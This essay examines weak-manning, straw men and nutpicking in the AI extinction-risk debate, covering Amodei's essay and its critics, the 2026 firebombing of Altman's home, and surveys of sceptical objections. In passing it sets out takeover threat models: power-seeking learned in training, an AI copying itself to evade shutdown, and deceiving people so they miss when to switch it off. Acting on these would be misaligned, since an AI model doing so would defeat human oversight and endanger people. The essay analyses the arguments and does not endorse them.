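# Weak-manning and nutpicking in the AI risk debate

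## Straw men, weak men and nutpicking: what the terms mean

Researchers, company founders and critics disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill humanity or permanently take away its control. Much of what each side knows about the other comes from quotations chosen by the other side's opponents. A writer can quote accurately and still weak-man or nutpick. Weak-manning means answering a real but poor argument as though it were the other side's best or only one. Nutpicking means presenting a group's most extreme or foolish members as though they were typical.

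In September 2026 a sceptic, a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, wrote in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* that if people cut off the machine's power, chips, cooling or network, it "in most scenarios" stops. A year earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who saw only these two lines would think that sceptics say "just unplug it" and that worried people predict certain death.

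Both lines are genuine, but they give a false picture of the debate. The sceptic's case goes well beyond the idea that we could pull the plug. He argues that AI depends on technicians and supply chains that people run, so a real superintelligence would see that destroying people was foolish. He ranks cyberattacks and hasty mass layoffs ahead of any machine takeover, and he thinks the most likely outcome is an expensive disappointment. Yudkowsky and Soares do mean what their title says, but it is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and many people who share their fear think extinction is far less likely. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a joint sentence, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reproduces: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The sentence also compares the risk with pandemics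 and nuclear war, but it gives no probability.

A quotation is evidence that one person said something. A writer who uses it to describe a whole camp also claims, usually without saying so, that it is typical of the camp or is the camp's best argument. Checking the quotation against its source does not test that claim. Any fault lies in what the writer left out, which the reader cannot see.

### Straw man, weak man, hollow man

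Logic textbooks have long described the straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's argument that a critic attacks in place of the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin argued that the textbooks had missed a form. Brian Ribeiro restates their distinction in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008). In the representation form, a critic misstates a specific argument. In the selection form, the critic answers a relatively weak opponent and so misstates the strength of the opposition or the state of the debate. Philosophers now usually call the selection form the weak man. Aikin later worked with John Casey on the hollow man, an argument that a critic invents and attributes to unnamed opponents. Aikin and Casey's *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) explains the straw man, weak man and hollow man with examples.

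In their example of a straw man, one philosopher reports that many people want their association to amend its costly and stressful system of job interviews, and another answers that abandoning the system would be undesirable. Nobody had proposed abandoning it. A close parallel in the AI debate is an exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of AI risk, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who is worried about it. Pinker wrote that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals up to a superintelligence "consisting of perfect omniscience". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument requires only that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that at some point one of them surpasses humans. If that is an accurate account of his view, proving omniscience impossible does not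 refute it. Pinker could answer that some other worried writer does rely on near-omniscience. He would then have to name that writer, and he would face a different charge, of choosing a weak opponent.

Critics often make the same substitution with an AI's motives, attacking the idea of an AI that hates people. But Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that those who expect doom have long argued that a machine could kill everyone without malice.

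A weak man attacks an argument the opponent actually made, without distorting it. Aikin and Casey describe three steps. The critic selects the weakest of the opponent's arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent's whole case or competence. In their example, a woman defends local food on several independent grounds, including that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and supports local farms. Her critic argues, perhaps correctly, that shorter transport saves very little fuel, then calls the whole movement ludicrous.

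Suppose a worried writer takes the Live Science line about interrupting the power, objects that a capable system could copy itself to machines elsewhere, and concludes that sceptics have no serious case. The objection is a good one, and the essayist himself remarks that an AI can copy itself and run as many instances. But it doesn't answer his doubts about whether the technology will cover its costs, or his view that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people around. It is fair to answer the Live Science line, and the writer weak-mans the sceptics only by treating that answer as a refutation of them all.

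*The weak man*, a post on the blog The Non Sequitur, compares a straw man to beating up somebody who shares Mike Tyson's name, and a weak man to drugging the real Tyson before the fight. In a reply under the post, a commenter who is apparently Talisse explained that weak-manning does damage because an audience that does not know the debate takes the beaten argument for the best one available, and so sees no need to wait for a rejoinder. The effect depends on the audience, since a specialist will notice that the better arguments are missing.

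Aikin and Casey's hollow man can be recognised by a phrase such as "some say", which hides who is supposed to hold the view. They cite a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan wrote a crude speech about abortion and women and attributed it to "some left-wing men", none of whom she named. The Live Science essay comes close to this. Its headline denies that an evil digital god is about to awaken, and its text denies that the most likely danger is such a god waging a Hollywood-style war, but it names nobody who predicts either. The one theorist of AI risk it names is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thought experiment concerns a machine that ruins the world by making paper clips, without any malice. This vagueness doesn't prove that the view was invented, though. Editors often write headlines, and somebody may well have predicted an evil god, in which case a sceptic could answer the charge by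 naming that person.

According to the philosopher Mary Leng, quoted on the blog ayjay, Aikin and Casey's book *Straw Man Arguments* warns against calling out a fallacy by name instead of discussing the matter. Aikin and Casey call this the Harry Potter fallacy, because people who do it treat the names as spells. A steelman, by contrast, is the strongest version of an opponent's argument that one can build, and an iron man is a version so improved that the opponent no longer holds it.

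### Nutpicking

Nutpicking concerns people, whereas a weak man usually concerns arguments. The word dates from August 2006, when Kevin Drum, a liberal blogger at the Washington Monthly, held a contest to name the practice of searching open comment threads for a few cranks and offering them as evidence that liberals are crazy. The editor Bill Wasik judged the entries and chose "nutpicking", which a commenter called BlueMan had proposed. The online dictionary Word Spy now defines the term more broadly, as the claim that the most outrageous member of a group is typical of it.

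Drum thought the practice "almost self-discrediting", as he recalled years later in Mother Jones. He reasoned that if a critic's best evidence of madness is a few anonymous blog commenters, the madness cannot be very common. This is sound, since a critic who had found a senator saying the same thing would have quoted the senator. But it works only on readers who notice who is speaking, and a critic can obscure that with a phrase like "activists say". It also doesn't apply to prominent people. Yudkowsky co-wrote a bestseller, so a sceptic who quotes him is not relying on anonymous commenters, whether or not he speaks for the rest of his side.

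Drum later extended his complaint to reporters who search Twitter for theatrical remarks without checking whether the author has any serious following. The journalist David Weigel, in a 2012 article that Word Spy quotes, distinguished nutpicking from interviewing voters at random and printing a foolish answer. Reporters are nutpicking when they look for the worst examples, such as by photographing and quoting only the most bigoted people at an event.

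An attack in April 2026 is harder to classify. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People later learned that the attacker had joined the online chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and had written about 30 messages there. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira describes how critics accused people worried about extinction, himself included, of calling for violence. Shapira, a PauseAI member with a stake in the dispute, says others on the server had told the attacker plainly that violence was not what they did. It is nutpicking to infer the attitudes of everyone who shares the attacker's fear from his case, but reporting the attack was not nutpicking, because an attack is news whoever commits it.

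### The two selections

A reader who learns about a position only from its opponents sees material that has been selected twice. The position's supporters first choose which arguments and evidence to present, and then its opponents, who want the opposite outcome, choose which of those arguments and which speakers to report.

Suppose ten considerations bear on a claim: three strong reasons for it, three weak reasons for it, and four reasons against it. The claim's supporters, like most advocates, leave out the four reasons against it, so only the other six reach the public. The opponent then writes about those six and repeats the three weak ones.

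The advocate's choice favored the claim and the opponent's hurt it, but the two do not cancel out, because they remove different reasons. An opponent who knows the four reasons against the claim will bring them back as evidence, but nobody this reader follows has a motive to bring back the three strong reasons for it. The reader ends up with four reasons against and three weak reasons for, although the original ten were far more evenly balanced.

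Neither choice has to be dishonest. An opponent may repeat a weak argument because people shout it loudest or because it fits in a sentence, and advocates do not always lead with their best material. A speaker can also be chosen for ordinary reasons. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* and Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, all sceptical pieces from September 2026, begin with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation was the news, so he was the natural place to start. Prospect's writer calls him a junior researcher but goes on to discuss Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate with similar fears, so a reader who stopped after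 the first paragraph would not know that senior figures share the worry.

Some editors avoid the second selection. Zeteo published an essay by Soares the day before it ran Paris Marx's sceptical one, so its subscribers could read each side in its own words. They still had to allow for the first selection in both essays.

### Who is arguing

The worried camp consists of people who think advanced AI could plausibly kill or permanently disempower humanity. They often state a personal probability of disaster, which they call p(doom). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%, according to Prospect. Hinton has said 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexander says 20%, and Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, says 25%, the figure in the title of Shapira's *Google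 DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not, though "not guaranteed". Near the most pessimistic end, The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* includes a guess that someone born today is more likely to die by AI than to graduate from high school. The estimates vary widely, though they are not all directly comparable because some cover a decade and others have no date. The proposed remedies differ too. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down, while the Imagining the Digital Future contributor wants a ban on developing more powerful systems.

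Sceptics think, for different reasons, that the danger is very unlikely, manageable or a poor use of attention. Some doubt AI's capabilities. The TechCentral.ie columnist holds that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and cannot reason. This position has become harder to defend as the systems improve, and Pinker has conceded that he underestimated them. Others doubt that AI would have hostile goals. Pinker thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to a report on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), and he worries instead about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. Some sceptics trust people to intervene in time. The Live Science essayist, for example, expects governments to force a pause after a bad enough cyberattack. Still others put present harms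 first. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, lists disinformation, fake sexual images and faulty facial recognition among the damage that deserves attention now. One person can hold several of these views, and answering one does not answer the others.

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, are a separate group that overlaps with the sceptics. Some sceptics do not want faster development. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* dismisses superintelligence but still calls for intervention against the laboratories trying to build it. The overlap is easiest to see in the argument that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, which suits both groups. Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* makes that argument, but also supports a clear international statement against using AI to design deadly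 viruses. An accelerationist may agree more with Yudkowsky about the power of the technology than with a columnist who thinks that a language model cannot reason.

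## The worried camp's complaint: judged by its crudest arguments and its fringe

People who fear an AI catastrophe complain that others judge them by arguments the careful ones do not make, and by people who do not speak for them. Two episodes from 2026 best support the complaint. In January the head of an AI company described the pessimists' reasoning in a long essay, and several pessimists replied that his description was wrong. In April police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and some commentators blamed the whole movement for the attack.

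### Amodei's account of the pessimists

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the essay. He belongs to the worried camp, since he thinks AI systems could eventually threaten all of humanity, although he also thinks the odds of avoiding this are good. His critics here belong to the same camp but are more worried than he is.

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei begins with rules for discussing the risks, and one of them is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He grants that many people have thought soberly about the dangers for years. But when worry peaked in 2023–2024, he writes, "some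 of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, a backlash followed, and by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

Further on, Amodei describes two opposing views on whether a very capable AI would turn against people. Some optimists think it can't happen, because developers train models to do as they are told and a model has no more source of murderous impulses than a robot vacuum. In a footnote, Amodei says he doesn't think this is a straw man and names the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone who, as he understands it, holds this view. He attributes the pessimistic view to "many who adopt the doomerism" and names nobody.

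He does explain how the pessimistic argument works. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power is one of a few strategies that help with almost all of them. The model learns this general lesson, so it either wants power or reasons its way towards it in each new task. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes control of it at people's expense.

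Amodei objects that this is a "vague conceptual argument" that its holders mistake for "definitive proof". He also thinks it hides an assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by calculating consequences. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the human writing they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these characters more than it installs a new goal.

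### The single goal

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the essay was good in many respects but weakest where Amodei criticises people more worried than himself. He called the sentence about a single goal a clear straw man. He credited Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with pointing out that a whole book already sets out the real position, presumably *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz added that a language model would summarise that position far better than Amodei had.

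MIRI called the single-goal reading a common misconception and circulated Yudkowsky's explanation of where it comes from. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, uses the example of a machine whose only goal is paperclips. He says he gave it one goal because that is easier to explain.

A machine that wants only paperclips might score each possible action by the number of paperclips it expects to result. If it also wanted staples, it might score actions by 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples. The score could also include 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks and a hundred further terms, each levelling off at its own rate as the machine gets more of that thing. More factories, energy and raw materials would still raise almost every term, and none of the terms would involve people, so the machine would have the same reason to take resources from people as when it wanted only paperclips. This is why Yudkowsky says that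 the number of things the machine wants has no bearing on the danger.

The straw man charge is right about the word "single". Amodei took a simplification that Yudkowsky used for teaching and presented it as a premise of the argument. Showing that future models will have a thousand goals would not refute the paperclip argument.

But Yudkowsky's reply depends on which goals the machine has. It remains dangerous only if none of its many goals gives enough weight to keeping people alive and in charge. Amodei's evidence that models absorb human motives from human writing is a reason to think that one of the goals might. A pessimist could answer that a rough imitation of human concern may go badly wrong in a very powerful system. This disagreement is about what training puts into a model, and the number of goals doesn't settle it.

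The straw man charge is weaker against two other parts of Amodei's sentence, the word "coherent" and the idea that the AI pursues its goal by calculating consequences. Mowshowitz denies that the argument needs a calculating AI, since he thinks a system guided by virtues or fixed rules would also conclude that it should grow more powerful. But he also says that the psychological complexity of today's models is a way of coping with their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and "effectively act optimally". This is close to the assumption that Amodei found in the pessimists' argument. Mowshowitz states it openly and reasons that people lose such complications in a field once they become very good at it.

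Amodei grants that models become more coherent as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. The two men differ mainly over how well the messy behaviour of present systems predicts the behaviour of much stronger ones. A reader told only that Amodei had attacked a straw man would not learn that this question was open.

### From "inevitable" to "probable"

Amodei's pessimist also believes that training will "inevitably" produce AIs that seek power. Some worried people do use the word. Mowshowitz himself writes that it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some AI instances will become misaligned, meaning they will act on aims their developers did not intend. He adds that if this does not become catastrophic, it will be because people acted wisely and prevented it. Still, the claim of inevitability is the version of the pessimists' case that is easiest to attack. Neither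 Hinton's 10 to 20% risk estimate nor a 60% forecast requires anything to be inevitable.

Amodei's conclusion weak-mans the pessimists. Having argued that they lack definitive proof, he rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". But an argument can fall short of proof and still make its conclusion likely, so the lack of proof is no reason for someone who thinks disaster is more likely than not, and never claimed to have a proof, to change their mind. Amodei's further objection, that clean theoretical stories about AI have often turned out wrong, does apply to the claim that disaster is probable. But the objection about proof, which he puts first, defeats only the strongest claim, which is the hardest to defend.

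After rejecting the pessimistic position, he offers a "more moderate and more robust version" of it and says this version concerns him. He therefore stops well short of the full weak man, which ends by dismissing the other side.

### Critics without names

Harlan Stewart, in a response Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI companies discredit their critics by caricaturing their arguments and portraying them as "crazy weirdos", and that the companies keep deniability by never specifying which critics they mean.

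This sounds like an accusation of inventing a hollow man, but that term doesn't fit the single-goal argument, which has a well-known source in Yudkowsky's paperclip machine. Amodei distorted the argument and didn't name its source.

The "least sensible voices" are harder to classify, because nobody can check a description of unnamed people. Such people probably existed. Mowshowitz concedes that his own side made mistakes in those years, among which he counts the letter calling for a pause in AI development and some proposed laws that would have applied to models trained with too little computing power to be worth regulating. But neither is an example of quasi-religious thinking, and he thinks most of those involved were "extraordinarily restrained". The passage isn't plain nutpicking either, since Amodei says in it that many others were sober.

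The essay comes closest to a true hollow man when Amodei puts a sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to no one: "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake!" He is discussing costly regulation, and he warns that this attitude leads to backlash. Some campaigner may have said something like this, but without a name the reader can't tell whether it is a common view, a rare one or Amodei's own paraphrase of a mood.

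Leaving out names also made one description apply to people it was not written for. Amodei first uses "doomerism" for loud social media accounts with off-putting language. He then says that many people who adopt doomerism hold the argument about power-seeking, which he says is at least 20 years old and which MIRI's researchers have defended at length. Readers then associate that argument with the social media accounts. Amodei named LeCun when he described the optimists, so he evidently saw the use of naming someone who holds a view. If he had also named Yudkowsky for the opposite position, readers could have compared the summary with the book.

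Summaries repeated the simplified picture. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a university summary, places Amodei on a middle path between "quasi-religious" doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. That scheme leaves out the many sober thinkers whom Amodei had credited. A social media summary that Mowshowitz links to, with about 3 million views, also presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

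Stewart's other objections are about evidence rather than misrepresentation. He says the companies dismiss arguments as too "theoretical" while defining "empirical evidence" so narrowly that they can only get it by continuing to build. He says they demand that critics prove disaster, when developers should have to show that the project is safe. He also thinks it odd to predict superhuman machines within years and still expect enough time for trial and error. These objections may be right, but Amodei could reject them all and still describe his opponents' views accurately.

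Mowshowitz makes the kind of mistake he complains about when he responds to the word "quasi-religious". He blames the backlash chiefly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, who, he writes, use far worse religious language "constantly". His example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling AI the "Philosopher's Stone". Andreessen is a fair person to quote, since he is rich and influential and Mowshowitz considers him an architect of the backlash, but one phrase can't show that a whole side constantly talks this way. The response also doesn't apply to Amodei, who says in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

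Amodei attributes the backlash to the manner of the warnings, while Mowshowitz attributes it to money and to time having passed without anyone dying. Neither gives much evidence, and both causes could have contributed.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but hurting no one. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, the authorities allege that he smashed glass doors there with a chair and told security he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

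The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Rodriguez's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the incendiary device. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No conviction has been reported, but The Decoder presented his guilt as fact in its headline, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

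His fear of AI is well documented. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint as quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. In it he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. It also listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Between January and March he had published six long posts on the newsletter service Substack. One, on human extinction, praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas.

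His links to organised groups are much weaker. According to PauseAI, as reported by The Decoder, he joined its Discord chat server, which is open to anyone, about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In early December he wrote there that midnight was near and it was "time to actually act", and a moderator threatened to ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI banned him only after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, following the usual procedure, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

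The count of 34 comes from PauseAI, which had a strong reason to distance itself from the suspect, but other details fit its account. Duffy reported for CNN, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that the suspect had also visited the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that campaigns to end the development of advanced AI. He asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting once it told him yes.

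Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk. PauseAI said that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Stop AI said that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence and that it had removed its co-founders the previous year, after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". A critic can cite this to show that the movement has had trouble at its fringe, and it is better evidence than the accused's messages because the co-founders had led the group.

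Duffy also found one user on X calling the accused a hero and others calling the attack justified. The word nutpicking, which came out of a contest Kevin Drum ran, was coined with anonymous commenters like these in mind. Duffy keeps them in proportion by calling them a fringe and opening with the groups' condemnations. But her article groups several different grievances under the heading of an "anti-AI movement", including opposition to data centres, which people can hold without any opinion about human extinction. Three days before the attack, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note against data centres.

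### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Some critics made a more serious charge than guilt by association. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepts that the groups' disavowals seem sincere but argues that sincerity doesn't help, because the danger lies in the ideas, whatever the leaders intend.

He points out that prominent people such as Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, a leading figure at the Future of Life Institute, say that AI could end the human species. He claims that many in their movement are utilitarians, who judge an act by its total effect on everyone's welfare, and that on this view a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. Petitions come first, but if they fail and the companies carry on, he sees "no logical ceiling on justified action". He complains that no leading figure has explained what people should do then.

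A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than any ordinary crime could cause. But a consistent utilitarian would compare the harm an act does with how much it reduces the threat, not with the size of the threat. Burning one executive's gate does not obviously reduce the threat at all. Amodei gives a reason in his essay, where he argues that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast.

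The critic can reasonably reply that when eight billion lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one part in a million is worth 8,000 expected lives, and a frightened young man may easily persuade himself that his act does that much. He could as easily conclude that an attack raises the risk, since it may discredit the people trying to slow AI down. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared that kind of damage. But the sociologist Doug McAdam of Stanford told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that this movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" as people criticised its fringe. If he is right, worried people cannot base their case against violence on the claim that it never works.

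They also answer that some acts are wrong even when the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harms. PauseAI's statement that everyone deserves to be safe is an answer of this sort, and it does limit which actions can be justified. The Dossier writer asserts that most people in AI safety "openly embrace" utilitarian ethics but offers no evidence, and his argument fails against anyone who accepts firm limits on what one person may do to another. It keeps some force against those who do not, and they owe him an explanation of why their reasoning doesn't justify such acts.

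The argument would also apply to anyone who warns of a catastrophe, such as nuclear war. Industry executives, including Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction that the Dossier writer counts against the movement. If the statement incites violence, then Altman helped to incite the attack on himself. Even if warnings do sometimes push unstable people towards violence, that would be a reason to choose words carefully, but it would not make the warnings false.

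It is uncertain how much the ideas contributed in this case. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted, while the accused's public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. According to Courthouse News, she told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Both descriptions could be true. A person in a mental health crisis can still plan, and the crisis may have centered on fear of extinction but had other causes. PauseAI makes the opposite causal claim to Dossier's, that people become more dangerous when they have no peaceful outlet for their fears. This case gives that claim little support, because if the accused did throw the bottle, he had peaceful outlets available when he did so.

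The Dossier writer refers to "a new wave of political violence" in his subtitle and says in his headline that the movement's followers are acting on its ideas. One of the two incidents he counts that weekend was gunfire outside Altman's home early on the Sunday. The Advocate reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, and neither account connects them with fears about AI. His evidence for a wave is therefore one accused man. Whatever one extreme member can show about a group, a critic should at least count only members whose link to the group is documented.

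People had been quick to assign blame. Altman's first response, before the public knew who was responsible, linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew the word and attributed it to a tough day. He also wrote that people's fear of AI is justified and asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric.

### The word "doomer"

Fortune carried the Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) under a headline that described the accused as "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The reporters say in their opening sentence that he opposed artificial intelligence and wrote about its supposed risk to humanity. The headline replaced this description of one man with the name of a group.

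Who counts as a doomer depends on who is speaking. Amodei uses the word for people who think disaster is inevitable or who approach the subject like religious believers, which leaves out Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei himself. In Dossier the word covers a well-funded coalition of intellectuals influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people in the worried camp call themselves doomers, as Shapira does in the title of his defence of the camp.

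The shifting meaning of "doomer" has some of the effect of nutpicking even when no one makes an argument. A reader who meets the word in a headline about a firebomb, and later sees it applied to a professor who puts the risk at 15%, may carry the first impression over to the professor, even though the second article contains nothing false. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur. Amodei says he means an attitude of mind, which is a narrower definition, but a definition in one essay can't change how readers have already learned to use the word.

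On the Tuesday after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible". When people put such ideas out, he said, "they do have consequences". He also said the company must make clear that AI will be good for people and their families.

Two days later Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on alignment (trying to make AI systems reflect human needs and values), publicly disagreed. He called the violence terrible and thought a small number of bad actors might have encouraged it. But he objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they should not express their concerns. He thought OpenAI's job was to earn trust by being honest about risks and uncertainty.

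Wolfe then read Lehane's full remarks and changed his mind about them. In a follow-up post, he said Lehane had been clear that OpenAI should describe AI's benefits honestly, and that people have "objective, legitimate reasons to have questions". Wolfe's objection to lumping critics together still holds as a principle, but he had directed it at a colleague based on a partial account of the colleague's remarks.

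## The sceptics' complaint: judged by "just unplug it"

Sceptics complain that writers worried about AI risk answer their silliest lines and ignore their arguments. "Just unplug it" is the standard example. A scholar who has argued at length that AI will change the economy slowly can be listed alongside people who think a superintelligence could be stopped with a hammer.

Lists of bad objections are the best evidence for the complaint. Worried members of AI risk forums swap lists of the ones they have heard, usually without saying who raised the objections. Campaigners publish tidier lists, and there are scholarly ones too.

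### Lists of bad objections

PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* answers six claims, under headings such as "AI cannot have goals or autonomy" and "Regulation will prevent AI risks". For each claim, it gives one or two sentences on what "skeptics" say, without naming any, and then a reply that is usually longer. It concludes that the sceptical arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning", which completes the weak man by generalising from a few poor arguments to a whole side. It does add that the subject needs more nuanced debate.

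PauseAI describes the page as a summary of *AI Risk Skepticism* by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023). Much of the paper's text comes from an earlier survey of the same name (2021), which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote alone. The 2021 survey sorted 35 objections into six groups and answered most of them in a few sentences each. The 2023 paper arranges the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so readers learn that the sceptics are wrong before reading any of their arguments.

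A survey should include weak objections, because people make them. Yampolskiy treats some sceptics fairly, and quotes Yann LeCun at length on why a machine would not want control over people unless somebody built that desire into it. But he also mentions a group of arguments "so weak they are not worth describing" and prints only their titles, including "Emus" and "Einstein's Cat". They come from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who gave his arguments joke names. The cat argument makes a real point, that being cleverer than somebody does not by itself give you control of them. Einstein's intelligence would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier. A writer worried about AI could answer that people do mostly control cats. Yampolskiy refers his readers to others who have replied to Cegłowski, but anyone who reads only the survey will think the arguments had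 no substance.

Another entry is titled "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". Yampolskiy calls this a common argument, but the only work he cites there is one by Yudkowsky, in support of the reply. This looks like a hollow man, though he probably didn't invent it. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from April 2023, also reports that people new to the debate focus on computers' lack of arms and legs. Beginners do make this objection, but it is a mistake to attribute it to sceptics in general.

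That post does name its opponents, quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith. It lists "Just turn the computer off, bro" among the objections. Because the post gave names, a commenter could check, and pointed out that Aaronson had asked only how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular would kill everyone. Doubting that the next model or two could do it is a much smaller claim than doubting that any AI ever could.

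### Tracing the entries

Yampolskiy's entry "We can Always just Turn it Off" reports the argument that people can simply switch off any misbehaving AI, "so we have nothing to worry about". He cites a 2015 article by Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot and later founded a brain research company. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote more of the article. Hawkins wrote that an intelligent machine copying itself across a computer network "could cause great harm, but it couldn't kill all humans", since people can always turn off a network, "even if painful". He also thought that a machine would have to go through the same slow process of discovery as people, which would leave time to change direction. Yampolskiy's entry leaves out both the possible harm and the slow pace of discovery.

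Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are already a primitive kind of malevolent AI, and that nobody can just turn those off. This is an effective reply to "just unplug it" on its own. But Hawkins had already granted that the machine would spread like a virus, and he proposed shutting down the network it spread through. The 2023 survey contains better replies to him. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and if it can deceive them, they may not know when they need to.

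Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add two more sources for the off-switch argument. One is a 2011 video in which the physicist Michio Kaku suggested putting a chip in the brains of robots as clever as monkeys, to shut them off if they have murderous thoughts. The other is the remark, true of chess machines, that anyone can pull the plug on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and "beat it into rubble with a hammer". They credit this to the web page on which the technologist Jaron Lanier published an essay, but the page also carries comments by other people, and they also cite it for an argument by the writer Kevin Kelly, so a reader can't tell who made the remark.

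The entry "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" has lost more. Both surveys say some scholars think the AI risk problem is trivial and that ordinary research will solve it as a by-product. The 2023 survey's example is Rohin Shah, who said in a 2019 interview that if the AI safety field vanished, "people will notice failures and correct them". The survey does quote his conditions, which were that the safety work already done would remain and so would conscientious researchers. He did not call the problem trivial. According to a footnote, he put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. The other 10% matches the low end of Hinton's estimate, although Shah's figure may cover outcomes short of extinction. Shah is an optimist who works on AI safety himself, but the survey uses him as an example of people who think the field has nothing to do.

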